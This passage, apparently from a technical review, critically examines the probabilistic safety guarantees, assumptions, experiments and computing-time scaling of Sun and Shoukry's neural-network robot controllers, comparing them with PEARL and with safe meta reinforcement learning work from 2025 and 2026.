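The 2022 extension relies on Gaussian process regression. In the dissertation, Sun assumes that the next state follows a normal distribution with mean $f(x,u) + \mu_g(x,u)$ and variance $\sigma_g^2(x,u)$, where $f$ is the nominal model, $\mu_g$ is the regression's estimate of the model error, and $\sigma_g^2$ is the uncertainty in that estimate. Theorem V.1 assumes this distribution is correct, and $\Delta$ has no term for error in it. If the real robot has a 1% chance per step of skidding into a crate, and the regression data contain no skids,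 the model might predict near-certain success over a 35-step run when the real chance of avoiding a crash is about 70%.

A subtler problem is that part of the variance reflects ignorance about a fixed error, such as steering that pulls slightly to the left. The finite model draws a new random error at every step, so errors to the left and right tend to cancel, whereas a real steering fault pushes the same way every time. More data would reduce this problem because the regression would learn the pull and include it in the mean.

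The Lipschitz constants are a smaller difficulty in principle, but an engineer needs numbers for them to calculate the bound. $L_i$ is easy to limit, because the weight projection keeps each network's slopes within known ranges. $\Lambda_i$ and $B_i$ depend on the robot and grow as it becomes more predictable. Reducing the standard deviation in the one-variable example from 0.5 to 0.05 makes both at least ten times larger. With no randomness, two nearby states lead to different points with no overlap, and no finite constant exists. The bound is therefore weakest for highly predictable robots, for which the absolute guarantee of the February 2021 paper is a better fit.

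Both theorems assume that the robot's state is measured exactly. This is a strong assumption because the controller chooses a network according to the cell the robot is in, so a small error near a border can make it choose the wrong one. In their vehicle tests, Sun and Shoukry measured the state with Vicon, a motion capture system. A robot in a warehouse would usually have to rely on its own sensors, and neither theorem includes a term for their errors. The absolute guarantee could probably be extended by computing reachable sets from every state consistent with the measurement, but fewer cells would then count as safe. In the extension, Sun and Shoukry name richer sensing as future work. Sun's dissertation covers a network that steers from laser-scanner images, but in a separate chapter about verifying a network that already exists.

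The map has to be correct too. The task can be new, but the software needs the position of every obstacle by the time it selects the networks. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who walks into the room afterwards until the software receives a new map and repeats the calculation. The proof of Theorem V.1 also assumes that every point in a cell has the same label. If an engineer enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal to fit the grid, the theorem applies to a slightly harder mission, and a robot that completes it also completes the original.

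Neither guarantee covers the path between time steps, where a robot that travels 0.3 metres per step could clip the corner of a crate. Enlarging each obstacle by 0.15 metres on all sides closes this gap, because every point on the path is within 0.15 metres of the robot's position at one of the two steps. The model also treats the robot as a point, so the obstacles need a further margin to allow for its body.

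### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

More recent work on safe meta reinforcement learning mostly drops the finite model and proves a different guarantee. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) gives a formula for adapting a controller to a new task so that the safety constraints hold after every update, not only at the end. This guarantee covers every step of adaptation, whereas the one in the Irvine papers covers every movement of the robot.

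Ni and Kamgarpour, in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, note that Xu and Zhu's guarantee assumes the new task is known. Their own doesn't. The agent knows only that the task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and it learns the rest from trial runs. It starts with a cautious strategy and gradually mixes in more rewarding ones. With high probability, every strategy it tries along the way satisfies

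$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \ge 0,$$

where $c$ scores how well action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ respects the constraint, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

This limits an average over many runs, so individual runs may still be unsafe. Like Xu and Zhu, Ni and Kamgarpour also assume that a single strategy satisfies the constraint with some margin in every possible task. For the average to be strictly positive, safe behaviour must earn positive scores, which can offset an occasional violation. The single-strategy assumption can be hard to meet. A robot that can stop may meet it by standing still, but the simulated wheeled robot in the Irvine papers moves at constant speed and can only steer, so it would need one manoeuvre, such as driving in circles, that avoids the crates in every room it might face.

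Other methods bound the risk of particular actions or runs. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* describes a mask over the learned controller that makes the probability of unsafe actions sufficiently small at all times, including during learning. Li and colleagues use the probability of staying safe indefinitely, which is closer to the February 2021 definition of safety. They prove that this probability satisfies a Bellman equation, a rule linking its value now to its value one step later, so the agent can learn to estimate it. The agent then uses the estimate to filter out dangerous actions.

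The Irvine guarantees are stronger in that they apply to individual runs. In the February 2021 paper the robot never collides, and in the extension it succeeds with a stated probability. They also require a map and a model of the robot's motion before it sets off. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent can begin without either, but it has to practise on the real task, and it is safe only on average while it does.

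## What the simulations, vehicle tests and timings show

Sun and colleagues give no figures for their wheeled-robot test in the conference paper's abstract, but the 2022 extension describes a test of the same kind in detail. The February 2021 paper reports earlier experiments on tasks known in advance.

### A task known in advance

In the February 2021 paper, Sun and Shoukry simulated the wheeled robot in two workspaces, with 160 controller partitions in each. They divided the first workspace into 552 abstract states, of which 400 were safe and reachable, and the second into 904, of which 632 were safe and reachable. The training data came from an expert controller that plans a few moves ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Each local network had only four hidden neurons. Computing everything from the reachable sets to the weight projection took about 16 minutes for the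 first workspace and 26 for the second.

Every plotted run avoided the obstacles and reached the goal, including some that started close to an obstacle or heading towards one. The safety proof already covers every start in a safe cell, so the lack of collisions is mainly evidence that the software works as intended. The plots are more informative about reaching the goal, which the proof covers only if every local network passes a separate check.

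Both this paper and the 2022 extension compare the method with ordinary imitation learning, which trains one network to copy the expert's commands. In the extension, Sun and Shoukry tried many network sizes, and the best networks ranged from two hidden layers of 10 neurons to three of 128. They found starting points from which these networks steered the robot into an obstacle, while the Irvine controllers steered it safely to the goal.

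One crash is enough to prove a network unsafe, so the comparison shows that using a bigger network didn't remove the danger. Sun and Shoukry picked starting points where the imitation networks failed and give no failure rates, so the comparison doesn't show how common failures were. They also write that their framework always achieved the mission goals and cite Theorem V.2 in support, but that theorem only limits how far the controllers can fall short of the best possible controller.

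### Five unseen workspaces

The extension's most direct test of generalisation uses a simulated robot that moves 0.3 metres in each one-second step. Sun and Shoukry divided its heading into eight intervals and its controller coefficients into 240 partitions. They trained only the 658 local networks needed for a single training workspace, each with six hidden neurons. Each network trained for 800 episodes, and then its weights were projected once. The total time was 2,368 seconds, or 3.6 seconds per network. A full library would have been far larger, since three abstract states alone would need 720 networks.

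The robot then reached the goal without a collision in five new workspaces. In one of them, the path took 35 steps and used 28 networks that weren't in the library. The software copied the nearest existing networks and fine-tuned each copy for 80 episodes, which took 10.5 seconds in total. At the earlier rate, training 28 networks from scratch would have taken about 100 seconds. Fine-tuning took less than 0.4 seconds per network and each step lasts a second, so the software could in principle train the networks as the robot moves. The 10.5 seconds doesn't include computing the finite model or the activation map.

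The 28 new networks must have controlled at least 28 of the 35 steps, so networks trained in advance controlled at most seven. In this workspace, the library therefore mainly supplied starting weights.

In the journal version, Sun and Shoukry describe the obstacles in these five workspaces as similar to those used in training. They also test a workspace with a very different number and arrangement of obstacles, where the robot succeeded from three starting positions. The results are encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that failed on one run in ten would still have a 43% chance of completing eight runs in a row.

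### A robotic car and a missing obstacle

The vehicle tests used PiCar, a small robotic car that runs the networks on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. In the February 2021 paper, the car safely drove several laps of a race track.

For the later tests, Sun and Shoukry trained all the local networks on a bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front wheel and one rear wheel. They used data from the real car only to estimate the model's error with Gaussian process regression. Because the networks were not trained on the real car's behaviour, these tests give better evidence than the simulations do that the method tolerates an imperfect training model.

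In one test, the experimenters removed part of an obstacle after the car's first lap. The software calculated a new activation map, and the car took a better route on its second lap. According to the journal version, the calculation took 0.47 seconds, fast enough for a workspace that changes twice a second. The existing finite model needed only a small update.

A removed obstacle is easier to handle because the old route remains safe. When a new obstacle appears, the robot may be heading for it while the software recalculates. At the simulated robot's speed, it would travel 14 centimetres in 0.47 seconds. The car's finite model was probably small, because the shortest such calculation in the 2022 extension's timing tables took 1.8 seconds, for a two-dimensional system with 324 abstract states.

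### The comparison with PEARL

PEARL is a meta reinforcement learning algorithm from 2019. *Supervised Meta Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Optimization for Manipulation Tasks* describes it as learning a probabilistic encoder of tasks so that it needs less training data. The encoder is a neural network that summarises trajectories from the current task in a few numbers, called the context, and estimates how uncertain they are. A second network, the controller, uses the context and the robot's state to choose a command. On a new task, PEARL collects trajectories and updates the context but keeps the weights of both networks fixed.

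Sun and Shoukry trained PEARL on four workspaces that differed only in the position of two obstacles along one axis. They gave it a context of five numbers. In one of the training workspaces, PEARL drove safely after collecting two trajectories. In three new workspaces, it was still unsafe after collecting 100 trajectories in each. The Irvine method, which fine-tuned networks where necessary, reached the goal safely in that training workspace and in all three new ones.

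The new workspaces were hard because they needed routes from a different homotopy class. Let $F$ be the part of the workspace outside the obstacles. Two routes $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ with the same start and end belong to the same class if there is a continuous function $h(r,t)$, with values always in $F$, such that

$$h(0,t)=\gamma_0(t), \qquad h(1,t)=\gamma_1(t),$$

and the start and end stay fixed for every $r$. Here $r$ measures how far the first route has bent towards the second.

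Suppose a crate is one metre wide and a route passes $s$ metres to the left of the crate's centre, with negative $s$ meaning to the right. Any route with $s$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ hits the crate. A learning algorithm that starts with a safe route on the left and changes $s$ in small steps has to try routes that hit the crate before it reaches the safe ones on the right. Its reward falls during those steps, so it may never cross over.

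PEARL is further limited because its weights stop changing when training ends. If every training workspace required a route on the left, the controller may never have learned to turn right, whatever the context. More trajectories make the context more precise but can't teach the controller a new manoeuvre, which probably explains why 100 trajectories didn't help. *Learning Task-Aware Abstract Representations for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports a related weakness, that context encoders tend to overfit to their training environments and then perform poorly on unseen tasks. Sun and Shoukry chose the workspaces with the homotopy problem in mind, citing earlier work on it by Cao, Kwon and Sadigh (2021).

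The Irvine method avoids the problem because its dynamic programming calculates the chance of success for each available choice on the new map instead of adjusting an old route. It can therefore switch from left to right at once.

But the Irvine method can only do this because it has a map and a model of the car's motion, whereas PEARL had to infer the task from its trajectories. The Irvine method could also train new networks for the new workspace, while PEARL could only change five numbers. So the result is good evidence that a robot with a reliable map and model should use them, but weak evidence about which method is better at learning an unfamiliar task, since only PEARL had to do that.

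PEARL is also an odd baseline for a safety test, because it maximises reward and has no separate safety constraint. More suitable baselines now exist, such as the methods of Li and colleagues and *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* achieved higher rewards than existing safe meta reinforcement learning methods in that paper's gridworld tests.

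An even more useful comparison would drop the neural networks and let the partitions' central controllers, which are simple linear formulas, steer the robot directly with the same activation map. The computed success probability would then be more reliable, because there would be no error from replacing a network with a formula. The networks should do better on goals that their training rewards, such as using less energy per run. The extension's experiments don't measure this, so they don't show whether training the networks was worthwhile.

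### How the computing time grows

Sun and Shoukry ran all their timing tests on one core of an Intel Core i9 processor. The results below come from the 2022 extension and cover the coarsest and finest grids they tried. Building the model means computing its transition probabilities, and assigning controllers means running the dynamic programming that produces the activation map.

| Abstract states | Controller partitions | Build model (s) | Assign controllers (s) |
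|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.1 | 21.8 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 13.3 | 193.2 |
| 4,096 | 100 | 145.6 | 383.8 |
| 4,096 | 900 | 164.6 | 3,444.4 |

Assignment time rises in proportion to the number of partitions, but roughly with the square of the number of abstract states. Each abstract state requires a sum over every state the robot might enter next, so four times as many states means about 16 times as much work. Assignment takes 57 minutes on the finest grid. Halving the sides of the cells in a three-dimensional grid would create eight times as many abstract states and raise this to about two and a half days. The software must repeat the assignment for every new map, so a fine grid isn't practical for a workspace that changes while the robot is driving.

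Building the model takes much less time because Sun and Shoukry used the demonstration-based shortcut, which considers only 25 partitions per abstract state. The February 2021 paper, which has no such shortcut, states that computing time grows linearly with the number of abstract states. In its own measurements, however, the time for the slowest step, drawing the arrows between cells, grew faster than linearly. Doubling the first workspace's grid from 552 to 1,104 cells raised the time for this step from 82 to 333 seconds, a factor of about four.

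Training a full library would take longer still. The journal version reports an average training time of 2.6 seconds per local network on the coarsest grid and 0.9 seconds on the finest. Sun and Shoukry suggest that the time falls because smaller cells need simpler networks. At 0.9 seconds each, training a network for every combination of 4,096 abstract states and 900 partitions would take about 39 days on one core. More cores would help, since an engineer could train the networks independently, but most would train only part of the library.

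The extension also tests systems with more state variables:

| State variables | Abstract states | Cells per dimension | Build model (s) | Assign controllers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 324 | 18 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 6 | 9.4 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 4 | 70.3 | 62.9 |
| 8 | 16,384 | about 3.4 | 311.2 | 158.4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3 | 1,581.9 | 441.7 |

The number of cells per dimension is the $n$th root of the number of abstract states, where $n$ is the number of state variables. Sun and Shoukry conclude that the algorithm can handle a high-dimensional system in a reasonable time, but the grid became much coarser as the dimension grew. Keeping 18 cells per dimension in ten dimensions would have required $18^{10}$ abstract states, or about 3.6 trillion. With only three cells per dimension, the grid would place a robot crossing a room in the left, middle or right third, which is rarely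 precise enough to steer it around a crate.

The test system is also simple for one with ten variables. It follows the rule $x^{(t+1)} = Ax^{(t)} + Bu^{(t)}$, with two commands and the identity matrix for $A$. Each step therefore adds $Bu$ to the state, and every state the system can reach from a given start lies in one plane. The algorithm doesn't exploit this, so the timings still show how long it takes on a grid with 59,049 cells, but they are little evidence of whether such a grid could control a real ten-dimensional robot. In the journal version, Sun and Shoukry acknowledge that their framework scales poorly, like other grid-based methods.

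They also timed the software on patrols of two to four goals among five obstacles, using networks trained in an empty workspace. The robot is meant to visit the goals infinitely often, but the software solved versions of the missions with a time limit, extending the limit until it found a solution. Missions with more goals needed longer limits, so assignment took longer, while the time to build the model stayed the same.

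### Success rates and the error bound

The journal version includes one test that measures success rates. Sun and Shoukry trained networks on the linear system without random error, then added a normally distributed error with a variance of 0.75 to each state variable when building the finite model. They sampled 50 random starting states for each grid and recorded how often the system reached a goal without hitting an obstacle. Finer grids had higher success rates, as the theory predicts. Fifty runs give only a rough estimate, because even if all 50 succeeded, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

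The error bound, $HZ\Delta$, can't provide the missing precision, because it is useless on the finest grid for any workspace of a sensible size. That grid has 4,096 cells, or 16 per dimension if the three dimensions are divided equally. A variance of 0.75 means a standard deviation of 0.87, which makes $\Lambda$ at least 0.92. For a mission of only ten steps with three automaton states, the bound is therefore at least 27 times the side of a cell. The bound is informative only below 1, which requires cells less than 0.04 wide. A workspace 16 such cells wide would span about 0.6, less than the standard deviation of the random error in a single step.

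The 2022 extension does not calculate the bound. It also gives no computed success probabilities for the runs it plots, so readers cannot compare the method's predictions with what the robot did.
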